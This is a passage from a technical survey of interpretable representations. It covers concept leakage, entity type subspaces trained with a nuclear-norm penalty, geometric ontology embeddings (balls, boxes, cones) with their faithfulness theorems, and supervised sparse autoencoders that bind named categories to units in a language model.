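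Typing can allow a lot of leakage. Undoing the sigmoid in t = σ(Eh) gives 60,000 linear equations for the 1,024 entries of h. If the columns of E are linearly independent, the exact probabilities determine the whole hidden state, and a classifier trained on them could use anything in it. Cosine similarity is less prone to leakage because only a few tens of categories contribute much to any one comparison. Rounding the probabilities reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, since even ten yes-or-no coordinates can encode 1,024 cases.

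*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as a predicted value Ĉ revealing more about the answer Y than the true label C does. This is written I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information. A second kind, leakage between categories, occurs when a coordinate reveals more about another category than the true labels would.

A low leakage score can, however, mean that a model's named coordinates do not determine its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage in four concept bottleneck designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicts its answer from the image rather than from its categories.

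### Larger lists and an unnamed remainder

Recent work has made the lists longer and generated them automatically. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) use yes-or-no questions such as "Is it about health?" as coordinates. They split 6.8 million texts into ever smaller clusters and have GPT-4o-mini write questions that distinguish each cluster from the others. This gives 861 questions at the second level of the hierarchy, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth.

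Longer lists of questions make it harder to see why two texts count as similar, because a person has to read every question answered "yes" for both. Oda and colleagues shorten the explanation by replacing each detailed question with the broader one it most nearly implies. They still compute similarity from the detailed answers, so the score stays the same, but the explanation is less exact. Even without this step, the third level performed almost as well as the fourth and left far fewer questions to read.

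*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with more than 33,000 named categories and an additional channel for whatever they don't cover. The categories come from tags that a pipeline extracted from millions of documents, not from a curated taxonomy. The model adds the named and unnamed parts just before its output layer, so the score of each possible next word is an exact sum of their contributions.

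The named layer and the unnamed channel take up 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The unnamed channel can carry information that the names don't cover, which makes the model less likely to hide that information in the named coordinates. With this channel, however, the names explain only part of each prediction. Madsen and colleagues found that this part grew as they trained models with more computation.

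## Training entity embeddings so that each type has its own subspace

A named coordinate gives each category a single number, which cannot show how the category's members differ. Jameel and Schockaert instead give each type (their word for a category) its own subspace, a flat part of a shared 300-dimensional space. People lie in one subspace and railway stations in another, and directions within each can represent properties such as a person's date of birth. This follows the theory of conceptual spaces, in which every domain has its own dimensions. Training also determines how many dimensions each type gets.

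### The four terms of the objective

Training minimises

J = αJ_text + (1 − α)(J_type + J_rel) + βJ_reg,

where α and β set the balance between the terms. On validation data, the best β was 300 and the best α between 0.4 and 0.7.

The text term adapts GloVe. Each entity e has a point p_e and each word j a vector w_j, and the term adds up

f(y)·(p_e·w_j + b_e + b_j − log y)²

over all entities and the words in their texts. Here y counts how often the word occurs with the entity, the b's are constants, and f reduces the weight of low counts. If the fit is good for "goals", then the vector for "goals" is a direction that orders entities by how often the word occurs with them. No space can fit every word, and Jameel and Schockaert assume that the best-fitting words are the ones related to important features. An ordinary GloVe term for pairs of words further constrains the word vectors.

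For the type term, each type has its own 301 movable points, one more than the number of dimensions. Every entity of that type should be a convex combination of these points, a weighted average whose weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The term is the sum of the squared distances between the entities and their convex combinations.

The relation term uses Wikidata facts that link two entities, such as a film and its director. TransE, an earlier method, gives each relation a vector r and trains the embedding to make director + r equal the film's vector. This works badly for a director with thirty films, because all thirty would need the same vector. Jameel and Schockaert keep this objective but also encourage the thirty films to lie in a low-dimensional subspace, as if "films directed by Steven Spielberg" were another type.

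### How the penalty removes dimensions

The type term alone does not constrain where entities lie. In a plane, each type would have three points, and the triangle they form could be large enough to enclose any set of entities, which would make the term zero.

The regularisation term, J_reg, penalises such triangles. For each type, M is the matrix whose rows are the differences between the type's first point and each of the others. Its rank is the dimension of the type's subspace. Minimising the rank directly is computationally hard, so Jameel and Schockaert penalise the nuclear norm, the sum of M's singular values. The singular values measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

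Suppose a type's three points are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 0.2), and its entities sit at these points. Then M has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.2). Its singular values are 3 and 0.2, so its rank is 2 and its nuclear norm is 3.2. Merging the first and third points at (0, 0.1) flattens the triangle into a line, which lowers the rank to 1 and the nuclear norm to about 3.0. But each entity at (0, 0) or (0, 0.2) is now about 0.1 away from the line, which adds about 0.1² = 0.01 to the type term.

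If both terms have equal weight and 8 entities sit at those corners, flattening reduces the nuclear norm by more than the 0.08 it adds to the other term. With 100 entities it adds 1.00, so the second dimension remains. The nuclear norm can remove a dimension completely because it pushes large and small singular values toward zero equally hard. A sum of squared singular values would not do this, because its push on a small value weakens as the value approaches zero.

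The penalty also pulls a type's points together, since halving every distance halves the norm. A type can therefore have a low penalty because it is compact or because it is flat.

### The dimensions it selected

Each type's subspace has at most 300 dimensions. The last column below gives the share of a random vector's squared length that would fall outside a subspace of that size.

| Type | Entities | Dimensions | Share outside |
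|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 191,211 | 288 | 4% |
| Railway station | 4,120 | 121 | 60% |
| House | 2,762 | 136 | 55% |
| Organization | 1,379 | 88 | 71% |
| Building | 1,269 | 52 | 83% |
| College | 858 | 33 | 89% |
| Automobile | 31 | 12 | 96% |
| Candy | 10 | 2 | 99% |

A subspace with 288 of 300 dimensions barely restricts where an entity can lie, since even a random point is close to it. The type term also applies only to members of the type, so nothing keeps a song or a river out of the subspace for humans. Checking whether an entity lies in a type's subspace is therefore not a valid test of whether it belongs to that type, least of all for humans.

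The number of dimensions a type has depends partly on how many entities it contains. As the triangle example suggests, every entity adds to the loss from flattening, while the penalty applies once per type. Very small types must have few dimensions, because ten points can never span more than nine. But houses have more dimensions than railway stations, even though the data contains fewer houses, and Jameel and Schockaert take this to mean that houses are more varied.

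They also intend the subspaces to follow the taxonomy, with the space of humans inside the space of living things. Houses and buildings in the table don't follow this pattern, because the 136-dimensional subspace for "house" cannot fit inside the 52-dimensional one for "building". "Building" also has fewer entities than "house", so the houses apparently did not count as buildings in the data.

### What the types add

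The main test is a set of 73 ranking problems, such as ordering countries by population. Jameel and Schockaert made each problem by pairing one of 26 numerical attributes from Wikidata with a specific type that had at least 30 entities with a value for that attribute. They did not use these attributes to train the embeddings, and they kept 20% of each problem's entities for testing.

The second test, which they call induction, is to find more members of a group. They removed a set of facts from training, such as which films Spielberg directed, and averaged the vectors of some of those films. They then ranked all films by their distance to that average. They scored the rankings by mean average precision (MAP), which is the precision of the list down to each correct film, averaged over the correct films and then over all the groups. The third test consists of 8,363 analogies of the form "a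 is to b as c is to what?"

| Version | Ranking correlation | Induction (MAP) | Analogy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.254 | 0.218 | 0.540 |
| Text and relations, no types | 0.266 | 0.225 | 0.549 |
| Text and types, no relations | 0.301 | 0.229 | 0.552 |
| No nuclear norm | 0.258 | 0.220 | 0.545 |
| Type points kept close, no nuclear norm for types | 0.295 | 0.231 | 0.550 |
| Full model | 0.319 | 0.231 | 0.591 |

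Types help most with ranking, where removing them lowers the correlation from 0.319 to 0.266. For induction they add only 0.006, and the full model scores only 0.013 higher than text alone. For analogies, types and relations each add about 0.01 to the text-only score, but together they add 0.051. This fits Jameel and Schockaert's view that relations help align the subspaces of different types.

Without the nuclear norm, the scores are close to those for text alone, as expected if the type term has no effect without it. But low dimension explains only part of the benefit, since keeping each type's points close together without penalizing their dimension recovers 0.029 of the 0.053 that types add to ranking.

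A correlation of 0.319 is still weak. The population direction ranks China, India, the United States, the Soviet Union and Brazil highest, and Malta, Bermuda, Monaco, San Marino and Barbados lowest. It separates the extremes well but puts Malta last, although Malta has more people than the other four. For the smallest types, each test set has only six entities, and the paper gives no margins of error for the averages.

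The comparison also lacks a version with shuffled types. If random groups of the same sizes improved the rankings too, the benefit would come from the extra regularisation and not from the taxonomy.

### Softer constraints

In *Semantically Smooth Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2015) ask only that entities of the same type be close together. They add one of two penalties to methods such as TransE. The first is the sum of squared distances between all pairs of entities in a category. The second draws each entity towards the average of 5 to 20 randomly chosen members of its category.

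The first penalty is lowest when all members of a category are at the same point, which would erase every difference between them. A subspace lets members spread out in some directions, although the nuclear norm still penalizes that spread. Guo and colleagues also allow each entity only one category and drop the smaller of any two overlapping categories, so their method cannot represent a hierarchy.

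On their largest data set, with 14,463 entities, they removed one entity from a known fact and ranked all candidates to fill the gap. The correct entity's average rank was 924 with plain TransE. The first penalty improved it to 574 and the second to 535. Adding each entity's category as an ordinary fact gave 658. Jameel and Schockaert wanted to include this method in their comparison but could not run it even on their reduced data. One obstacle is the number of pairs, since 191,211 humans form about 18 billion pairs.

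Jameel, Bouraoui and Schockaert (2017), in *MEmbER*, leave the type subspaces as they are and replace the text term. For each word, the new term looks for a boundary between the entities whose texts contain it and those whose texts don't. An entity's loss is

max(0, 1 − t(p_e·w + b))²,

where t is 1 if the word occurs and −1 if it doesn't. The loss is zero once the entity is far enough on the correct side, which is why this is called a max-margin constraint. Derrac and Schockaert had fitted similar boundaries to finished vectors, whereas MEmbER moves the entities and the boundaries together.

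Another version uses several parallel boundaries per word to sort entities by how strongly the word is associated with them. With curved boundaries, it reached a ranking correlation of 0.341, versus 0.312 for the 2016 model on the same newer data. MAP rose from 0.228 to at most 0.238. All these versions keep the type term, so the gains show the value of a better text term but provide little evidence about types.

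### Imposed and discovered structure

Guo and colleagues plotted the entities of their ten largest categories in two dimensions. After training with either penalty, the categories form clearly separate clusters. The penalty pulled each cluster together, so the clusters confirm that the training worked but are not evidence that the facts or texts contain those categories. The same is true of the subspaces for humans and railway stations.

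Researchers can test whether a model has discovered something only if they withhold it from training. For example, they could hide the types of some people and check whether the text alone places them nearer to the other people than to organisations. The better ranks that Guo and colleagues report are evidence of this kind, because the tested facts were not in the training data.

Numerical attributes are also evidence, because no term in the objective trains a direction to order countries by population. These attributes are "unseen" only in the sense that training did not use Wikidata's values. Wikipedia articles often state populations and birth dates, and the text term can learn from the words around them. The text-only version has the same advantage, so the comparison between versions is still fair.

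Whether an attribute counts as discovered depends on how the space was trained. Jameel and colleagues point out that MEmbER could also be trained on the known heights of mountains. This might well improve the space, but training would then impose a direction for height, and that direction could be tested only on mountains whose heights were left out of training.

Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert (2017), in *Inductive Reasoning about Ontologies Using Conceptual Spaces*, come closer to testing the categories themselves. They used the 2016 spaces to predict missing members of categories in SUMO, a general-purpose ontology. For each subcategory, they hid a third of its members and tried to find them among the members of its parent category. When the parent had at least 50 members, their method's F1 score was 0.757, compared with 0.379 for copying the label of the most similar entity.

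This result is only partly a discovery. The hidden members' SUMO labels were withheld, but their Wikidata types had already shaped the embedding space. If Wikidata has a type that matches the SUMO category, the category's members share a subspace by design.

### Naming the directions inside a subspace

The coordinates within a type's named subspace have no names of their own. As with GloVe, rotating the whole space leaves the objective unchanged, so the axes are arbitrary. Schockaert and Jameel's *Plausible Reasoning Based on Qualitative Entity Embeddings* plots the two-dimensional subspace for civilisations. The civilisations become roughly more recent from left to right and more populous or influential from bottom to top, but these labels come from looking at the plot.

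Bouraoui and colleagues use word vectors to name directions instead. In a type's n-dimensional space, they select the 5n words that the text term fits best, group them into 2n clusters, and average each cluster to get a direction. The words in each cluster label the resulting direction. The space for humans has 288 dimensions, so this would give 576 directions from 1,440 words.

To decide whether an entity in category A also belongs to subcategory B, the method fits a bell curve to each category's scores along every direction. If G is the height of a curve at the entity's score x, the method sums log G_B(x) − log G_A(x) over all directions and accepts the entity if the total is positive. The largest terms help explain the decision, for example by showing that the entity is more strongly related to a certain word than most members of A are. Adding the terms assumes that each direction provides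 independent evidence. An n-dimensional space has only n independent directions, so using 2n of them counts some of the evidence more than once.

Word labels can also be wrong. Jameel and colleagues fitted a direction to a web table of twelve people from baseball and found that the most similar word vector was "slugger", which means a powerful hitter. But the table ranks Yu Darvish, a pitcher, above Sadaharu Oh, who hit 868 home runs. Twelve people are far too few to determine a direction in a space of 100 or more dimensions, so the label needs to be tested on other players.

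### From type subspaces to language models

In its recent work, the group no longer trains a subspace for each type. *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs* (2024) fine-tunes language models to compare two entities at a time, for example to decide whether a banana or a cucumber is sweeter. These comparisons rank the entities but don't measure how much they differ, and the number of pairs grows quickly as entities are added.

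In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) again represent features as directions. They run a description such as "a very sweet food" through the model and use its vector as the direction for sweetness. A food's sweetness score is the dot product of its vector with that direction. Here the type is included in the input text. "Food item banana" worked better than "banana" in most models, partly because naming the type resolves ambiguities such as whether "orange" is a fruit or a colour.

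Before fine-tuning, the scores from Llama 3 8B put 53.5% of pairs of foods in the right order, averaged over six tastes, compared with 50% for guessing. The descriptions occupied a different part of the space from the foods. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 123 properties, each with seven examples written by GPT-4o, so that a description such as "long river" moved closer to the average of the Nile, the Amazon and other long rivers. Accuracy rose to 72.4%. Fine-tuning therefore imposed the alignment between descriptions and entities, but the accuracy on tastes is still evidence that the method works, because the training data contained no taste ratings.

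They also tested 20 numerical attributes from Wikidata, in two sets. After fine-tuning that also included ratings from other domains, the same model ordered 65.6% of pairs correctly in one set and 68.6% in the other. For normally distributed data, the 2016 model's correlation of 0.319 would correspond to ordering about 61% of pairs correctly, though the comparison is rough because the problems differ. The newer method needs no labelled examples of the attribute it is ranking. GPT-4.1 did much better when asked directly, ordering 81.0% and 89.4% of pairs correctly.

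A direction may score well because it tracks something other than the named attribute. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that language models often don't use their own numerical knowledge when they compare entities. It tests for shortcuts by checking whether answers are more accurate when the entity with the higher value is also the more popular one. The same check would be useful for the 2016 directions, since a direction that tracked popularity would also put China, India and the United States above San Marino.

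## Turning ontology axioms into geometric constraints

Jameel and Schockaert's type subspaces leave out most of an ontology. An axiom such as "every dog is a mammal" requires one region to lie inside another, and "no plant is an animal" requires two regions to stay apart. Methods usually impose these requirements by turning each axiom into a loss that is zero when the geometry satisfies the axiom and grows with the size of the violation. Training minimises the sum of these losses.

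### Soft constraints on relation vectors

The simplest axioms state that two relations are equivalent or inverse. Equivalent relations always hold together, like "spouse of" and "married to", while inverse relations are the same relation read in opposite directions, like "parent of" and "child of". In 2017, Minervini and colleagues added a penalty for each such axiom to the loss of existing knowledge-graph embeddings. The penalty is the distance between the two relations' vectors if they are equivalent, or between one vector and a transformed copy of the other if they are inverse.

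The constraint for an inverse relation depends on the embedding method. TransE represents a relation as a vector r from the subject to the object, so the inverse relation should have the vector −r. If "parent of" has the vector (2, 1) and "child of" has (−1.8, −1), reversing the second gives (1.8, 1), which is 0.2 away from the first. Training penalizes this difference. ComplEx, which uses complex numbers, needs the complex conjugate of the relation's vector instead. These constraints are soft, because enough contrary facts in the knowledge base can outweigh the penalty.

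*Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Simple Constraints* (2018) extends ComplEx to one-way implications. It keeps the entries of entity vectors nonnegative. If relation p implies relation q, it pushes the real parts of p's vector below those of q's and makes the imaginary parts equal. Every pair of entities then scores at least as high on q as on p.

### Categories as balls

Kulmanov, Liu-Wei and colleagues (2019), in *EL Embeddings*, turned categories into regions. Their method handles ontologies written in EL++, a logic that is common in biology because programs called reasoners can quickly derive everything that follows from its axioms. Each category is a ball with a learned centre and radius. The axiom "C is a kind of D" costs

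max(0, ‖c − d‖ + r_C − r_D − γ),

where c and d are the centres, r_C and r_D are the radii, and γ is a margin. With γ = 0, the cost is zero exactly when ball C lies inside ball D. If C and D are disjoint, the cost is

max(0, r_C + r_D − ‖c − d‖ + γ).

Suppose mammal is at (0, 0) with radius 2, dog is at (1, 0) with radius 0.5, whale is at (1.8, 0) with radius 0.5, and the margin is zero.

| Axiom | Calculation | Cost |
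|---|---|---|
| Every dog is a mammal | 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Every whale is a mammal | 1.8 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No dog is a whale | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

Moving the whale 0.3 to the left would bring it inside the mammal ball but raise the cost of its overlap with dog to 0.5. Moving it to (0, 1) satisfies all three axioms, since it is then 1 away from the centre of mammal and about 1.41 from the centre of dog. (The published losses also pull every centre towards a distance of 1 from the origin, which this example leaves out.)

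Relations are vectors, as in TransE. The axiom "every C has relation r to some D" has the loss max(0, ‖c + r − d‖ + r_C − r_D − γ), which is the inclusion loss after shifting ball C by r.

This works badly for many ordinary relations. If every child has a mother and a father, the shifted ball for children must lie inside both the mother ball and the father ball, so those two have to overlap. If every person has a parent who is a person, the shifted ball for people must lie inside the original ball for people. This is only possible if r is zero, which makes everyone their own parent in the model.

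Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* (2018) that this problem affects convex regions in general, not only balls. Suppose every wife has a husband who is married to her, anyone a wife is married to is a husband, and whether one person is married to another depends only on the difference between their vectors. If a husband at h is married to a wife at w, then the point w + (w − h) must also be in the husband region. Since w is halfway between h and that point, a convex husband region must contain w too. If no husband is a wife, both regions must be empty.

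### Why boxes replaced balls

An axiom such as "anyone who is both female and a parent is a mother" involves the overlap of the regions for "female" and "parent". If those regions are balls, their overlap is a lens rather than a ball. Kulmanov and colleagues worked out the smallest ball around the lens, but used a rougher loss because the gradients were too large. Even the smallest ball fits the lens poorly. For two circles of radius 1 with centres 1 apart, the lens has an area of 1.23, while the smallest circle around it has an area of 2.36.

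When two axis-aligned boxes overlap, their overlap is also an axis-aligned box. If female covers [0, 4] × [0, 2] and parent covers [2, 6] × [1, 5], the overlap is [2, 4] × [1, 2], and mother has to contain it. *Dual Box Embeddings for the Description Logic EL++* (Jackermeier, Chen and Horrocks, 2023) presents a box-based system called Box²EL. Its inclusion loss applies the ball formula to each coordinate separately, with half the box's width in place of the radius.

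Box²EL also replaces the single vector for a relation with two boxes, a head and a tail. Each category has a "bump", a vector that shifts the boxes of the categories it is related to. "Every C has relation r to some D" holds if C's box shifted by D's bump lies in r's head box, and D's box shifted by C's bump lies in r's tail box. The boxes for mother and father can therefore occupy different parts of the tail box for "has parent". On a small family ontology, Box²EL learned boxes that matched the axioms, while ELBE, an earlier box method that uses one vector per relation, learned overlapping boxes for mother and father.

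The disjointness loss in Box²EL is stricter than the logic requires. Two boxes are disjoint if they are apart in at least one coordinate, but this loss reaches zero only when they are apart in every coordinate. If every category has two disjoint subcategories, the average box width must at least halve at each level for the loss to be zero. After 20 levels, about the greatest depth of WordNet's noun hierarchy, it would be at most about a millionth of the original.

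### Cones and hyperbolic space for deep trees

Hyperbolic space has more room for a deep tree than ordinary space because a circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius. At radius 10, the circumference is about 63 in the ordinary plane and about 69,000 in the hyperbolic plane. A tree with three branches at every node has 59,049 nodes at its tenth level, which would be far too crowded on the ordinary circle.

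Poincaré embeddings use hyperbolic space, typically with general categories near the centre and specific ones near the edge. In *The Geometry of Meaning*, Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025) cite a result for the 1,182 WordNet categories below "mammal". In five dimensions, the average rank of a true link was 1.26, where 1 is perfect. *Language Models as Ontology Encoders* (2025) builds on methods that combine hyperbolic space with a language model, so that the wording of a category's name can help place it.

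Order embeddings represent each category as a point, and C is a kind of D if C's point is at least as large as D's in every coordinate. With mammal at (1, 1), dog at (2, 1) and whale at (1, 3), dogs and whales are both mammals, and neither is a kind of the other. The points that fall under a category form an unbounded cone, so there is always room for deeper levels of the hierarchy. But any two cones overlap, so order embeddings can't express disjointness. For example, the point (2, 3) is both a dog and a whale. *RegD* (2025) leaves order embeddings out of its ontology tests because they don't fit the other methods' loss functions.

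Anabalón and colleagues place each category in a three-dimensional spacetime, with its more general categories in its past light cone. Their method reproduced the mammal hierarchy exactly, and did the same for 82,115 WordNet nouns after they reduced each noun to a single path.

This is an impressive way to store a tree, but the method was given all the links it was scored on, so the score does not measure prediction. The main training step moves only the time coordinates and leaves each category at a random position in space, so categories that are close in space are not necessarily similar. A category's past light cone can also contain categories that are not its ancestors, so the method has to recover the hierarchy by stepping repeatedly to the nearest point in the past cone.

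### Results on biomedical ontologies

Jackermeier and colleagues tested these methods on the Gene Ontology, GALEN (a medical ontology) and an anatomy ontology. In one test, they trained on 80% of the axioms and ranked held-out axioms among alternatives made by swapping in other categories. In another, they trained on every axiom and ranked statements that follow logically from them. The table gives the median rank of the correct answer (lower is better).

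| Ontology | Held-out axioms, balls | Held-out axioms, Box²EL | Entailed statements, balls | Entailed statements, Box²EL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GALEN | 1,662 | 669 | 1,807 | 1,003 |
| Gene Ontology | 272 | 48 | 1,629 | 107 |
| Anatomy | 22 | 13 | 901 | 152 |

Box²EL did better throughout than the ball embeddings of Kulmanov and colleagues, but it ranked only 8–9% of the entailed statements in the top ten. A reasoner would derive all of them from the same axioms. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which lowers a statement's rank when other true answers score above it.

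*RegD* changes how these methods measure whether one region lies inside another. This change increased ELBE's F1 score by more than 45% on entailed statements from the anatomy ontology.

The axioms were more useful for predicting facts. Kulmanov and colleagues combined the Gene Ontology with known interactions between yeast proteins and held out 10% of the interactions for testing. Their method ranked the correct partner in the top 100 for 75% of these, compared with 54% for TransE on a simplified graph of the same data. Box²EL later reached 87%.

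### Logical faithfulness and its strong form

An embedding is logically faithful to an ontology when the statements that hold in the geometry are exactly those that follow from the ontology. Everything that follows from the ontology must hold in the geometry, which makes the embedding a "model" of the ontology in the logician's sense. Everything that holds in the geometry must also follow from the ontology, a requirement that *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings* (Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães, 2023) calls strong faithfulness. Weak faithfulness requires only that whatever holds in the geometry be consistent with the ontology.

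Suppose the only axiom is "every dog is a mammal", and an embedding gives both categories the same ball. The embedding is a model because the axiom holds in it. "Every mammal is a dog" also holds in it. The embedding is still weakly faithful, because that statement doesn't contradict the axiom, but it is not strongly faithful, because the statement doesn't follow from the axiom.

Strong faithfulness is desirable for general axioms but not for facts about individuals. An embedding that is strongly faithful to facts can place Rex inside the region for guide dogs only if the ontology implies that Rex is a guide dog. Such an embedding could never predict a new fact, as Lacerda and colleagues point out.

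### What the theorems establish

Lacerda and colleagues study ELH, a logic that can express "C and D", "has relation r to some C" and hierarchies of relations, but not negation. They prove that every ELH ontology has a strongly faithful embedding, even in one dimension, if a category's region can consist of separate pieces. If the regions must be convex, some ELH ontologies have no such embedding in one dimension.

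To see why, suppose one person is a parent, a swimmer and a chess player. If each category is an interval on a line, the three intervals share a point. Their common overlap runs from the latest start to the earliest end, so there are always two intervals whose overlap lies inside the third. The geometry might then imply that every parent who plays chess also swims, although the ontology does not imply this.

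Convex regions can represent any ELH ontology in normal form, where complex axioms are split into simple ones, if the space has enough dimensions. The proof starts from a "canonical model", a set of example elements that satisfies only the statements that follow from the ontology. Each element gets a vector of zeros and ones, with one coordinate for each category, one for each individual, and one for each combination of a relation and an element. A category's region is the convex hull of its members' vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them. The hull contains no other vector of zeros and ones, so it adds no false members to the category.

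The construction gives every category a named coordinate, but it is far too large to use. The canonical model has an element for every pair of categories, which for the Gene Ontology's 39,906 terms means about 800 million coordinates per relation. Kulmanov and colleagues used 50 in total. The theorem shows that a faithful embedding exists, but it doesn't show that training can find one of a practical size.

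Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove that some ontologies with n individuals and n categories need at least n − 1 dimensions when represented with convex regions. They also show that convex regions cannot represent every pair of relations that exclude each other. Suppose two chess pieces each have the "same colour as" relation to themselves and the "opposite colour to" relation to each other. If both relations are convex regions, a new piece placed halfway between the two would have both relations to itself, even though the relations exclude each other.

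Their limits for common graph embeddings are more severe. DistMult, ComplEx and SimplE score a fact with a bilinear formula, which multiplies the entries of the two entity vectors by weights for the relation. Suppose "mother of", "brother of" and "cousin of" all imply "relative of", and these implications must hold for every possible pair of entity vectors. Then the weights of all four relations must be multiples of one another, and the three specific relations fall into at most two chains of implication, so at least one of them must imply another unless "relative of" holds between everyone. Restricting the entity vectors, as *Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Simple Constraints* does by requiring nonnegative entries, avoids this limit.

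### Why zero loss is not correct inference

In the example of the identical balls, the training loss for the one axiom is zero, but the embedding still implies something false. Kulmanov and colleagues call embeddings trained without negative examples "underspecified". They therefore add random negative examples, but only for axioms about relations, and some of the statements treated as false may be true.

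A loss can also be zero when its own axiom is violated. Kulmanov and colleagues prove that zero loss, with a margin of zero or less, yields a model of the ontology. For axioms about overlaps, however, the proof relies on a loss based on the smallest ball containing the overlap, and they used a rougher one. For example, if C, D and E are balls of radius 1 in three dimensions, with their centres 1 apart and each centre 1 from the origin, the rougher loss for "whatever is both C and D is E" is zero even though part of the overlap of C and D lies outside E.

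Training rarely reaches zero loss, and small errors add up. If each ball in a chain of ten subclass links sticks out of the next by 0.05, the most specific ball can stick out of the most general one by 0.5. The geometry then almost satisfies each axiom, but may clearly violate a statement that follows from all ten.

One remedy is to make the axioms hard constraints. *BoxLitE* (Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) writes each subclass axiom as inequalities between the edges of two boxes. A solver then fits the boxes to the facts as closely as the inequalities allow. To keep the problem convex, the method uses DL-Lite, a simpler logic that can't express "anyone who is both female and a parent is a mother". It also reserves at least one coordinate per category, so the Gene Ontology would need at least 39,906. The solver guarantees only weak faithfulness, so dog and mammal could still end up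 with identical boxes.

In *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) measure how far current methods are from correct inference. They sort statements into entailed, contradictory and undetermined. If Rex is a dog, "Rex is a mammal" is entailed, "Rex is a plant" is contradictory, and "Rex is a guide dog" is undetermined. Most training relies on the closed-world assumption, so it lowers the scores of both undetermined and contradictory statements.

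The table shows their results for simple subclass statements in the Pizza ontology, a small, well-known example. Guessing would give 0.5 in the first two columns of numbers. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer.

| Method | Entailed scored above contradictory | Undetermined scored no higher than contradictory | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
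| Balls (Kulmanov and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Box²EL | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| TransE | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Mashkova and Hoehndorf tested seven methods and found none faithful by all of their criteria. TransE had the best mean reciprocal rank, yet it scored possible statements no higher than impossible ones 61% of the time. For axioms about overlaps, the ball methods put entailed statements above contradictory ones only 2–5% of the time, so the order was almost completely reversed. Mashkova and Hoehndorf trace this to the released code, which ignores the size of E in "whatever is both C and D is E". Box²EL scored 0.39 on the same axioms, which is also worse than guessing.

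Using contradictions instead of random statements as negative examples helped in all 12 tested combinations of method and axiom type. The share of wrongly ordered triples (one statement of each kind) fell by up to 0.13 but stayed above 0.43 in most cases.

Their strictest criterion also ranks the undetermined statements by the share of possible worlds where each holds. For example, with two individuals, three categories A, B and C, one relation r, and the single axiom "every A is a B", there are 576 possible worlds. "Anything with relation r to an A is a C" holds in 425 of them, so its target value is 425/576 ≈ 0.74. Counting worlds is infeasible for large ontologies. Also, a statement that holds in many possible worlds isn't necessarily likely in the real world.

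### What a faithful embedding says about other models

Lacerda and colleagues' construction uses only the ontology, so its vectors don't depend on anything a language model has learned. It would also reproduce the ontology's mistakes. For example, Wikidata has a chain of links from "city" to "mathematical object", so a faithful embedding has to place Paris among the mathematical objects.

A dog ball inside a mammal ball is therefore no evidence that a language model trained only on text represents dogs as mammals. Researchers would have to examine that model's own hidden states. For example, they could learn a map from the hidden states to the space of balls and check whether it places categories left out of the map's training inside the correct parent balls. Success would show that the hidden states contain information about the hierarchy, but not that the model uses it (causal faithfulness).

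## Binding categories to units inside a language model

An embedding computed from an ontology has named parts, but they are not connected to any language model. A supervised sparse autoencoder connects the names to a language model's hidden states. Researchers freeze the language model, train the autoencoder to reconstruct its hidden states, and reserve some of the autoencoder's units, called slots, for named categories. They use labels to train each slot to be active when the input involves its category. The other units have no assigned category and encode whatever else the reconstruction requires.

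The slot for "mammal" is named before training starts, so nobody has to search for a mammal unit afterwards. Because the match between slot and name is imposed, it is weak evidence that the slot represents the category. The informative tests are whether the slot works on new inputs and whether changing it changes the model's output.

### One slot per category

In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) present G-SAE, a method that adds one term to the reconstruction loss. Each slot has a value between 0 and 1, and the added term is the yes-or-no loss that Onoe and Durrett used for entity typing. They trained G-SAE on Llama 3 8B with labels for toxic text, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers.

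For all 26 categories, the assigned slot was the best single unit for detecting the category. The slots averaged 86% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best units of an ordinary autoencoder, which needed 41 units on average to match the slots. Härle and colleagues also score how completely one unit carries a category. They multiply the best unit's accuracy by the average of two numbers, one that is high if accuracy drops when that unit is removed and one that is high if adding more units improves accuracy little. G-SAE scored 0.52 and the ordinary autoencoder 0.27. A model in which no unit carried any information about the category would score 0.25, because accuracy would be 0.5 throughout and the two numbers would be 0 and 1, giving 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2.

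G-SAE treats each slot separately, so slots for "dog" and "mammal" could both be active. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the slots compete. It fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on invented biographies of 1,000 people. Its categories are six relations, which are kinds of fact a question can be about, such as birth city or employer. A softmax turns the six slot values into probabilities that add up to 1, and training raises the probability of the correct relation.

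At layer 6, in the middle of the network, the correct slot was the most active for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of those with new wording. Yang and colleagues then added a different slot's direction to the hidden state. For example, adding the "university" direction to a question about someone's birth date made GPT-2 name the person's university. This worked about 85% of the time at the best strength (the abstract gives 94.8%), but only 23% of the time at five times that strength.

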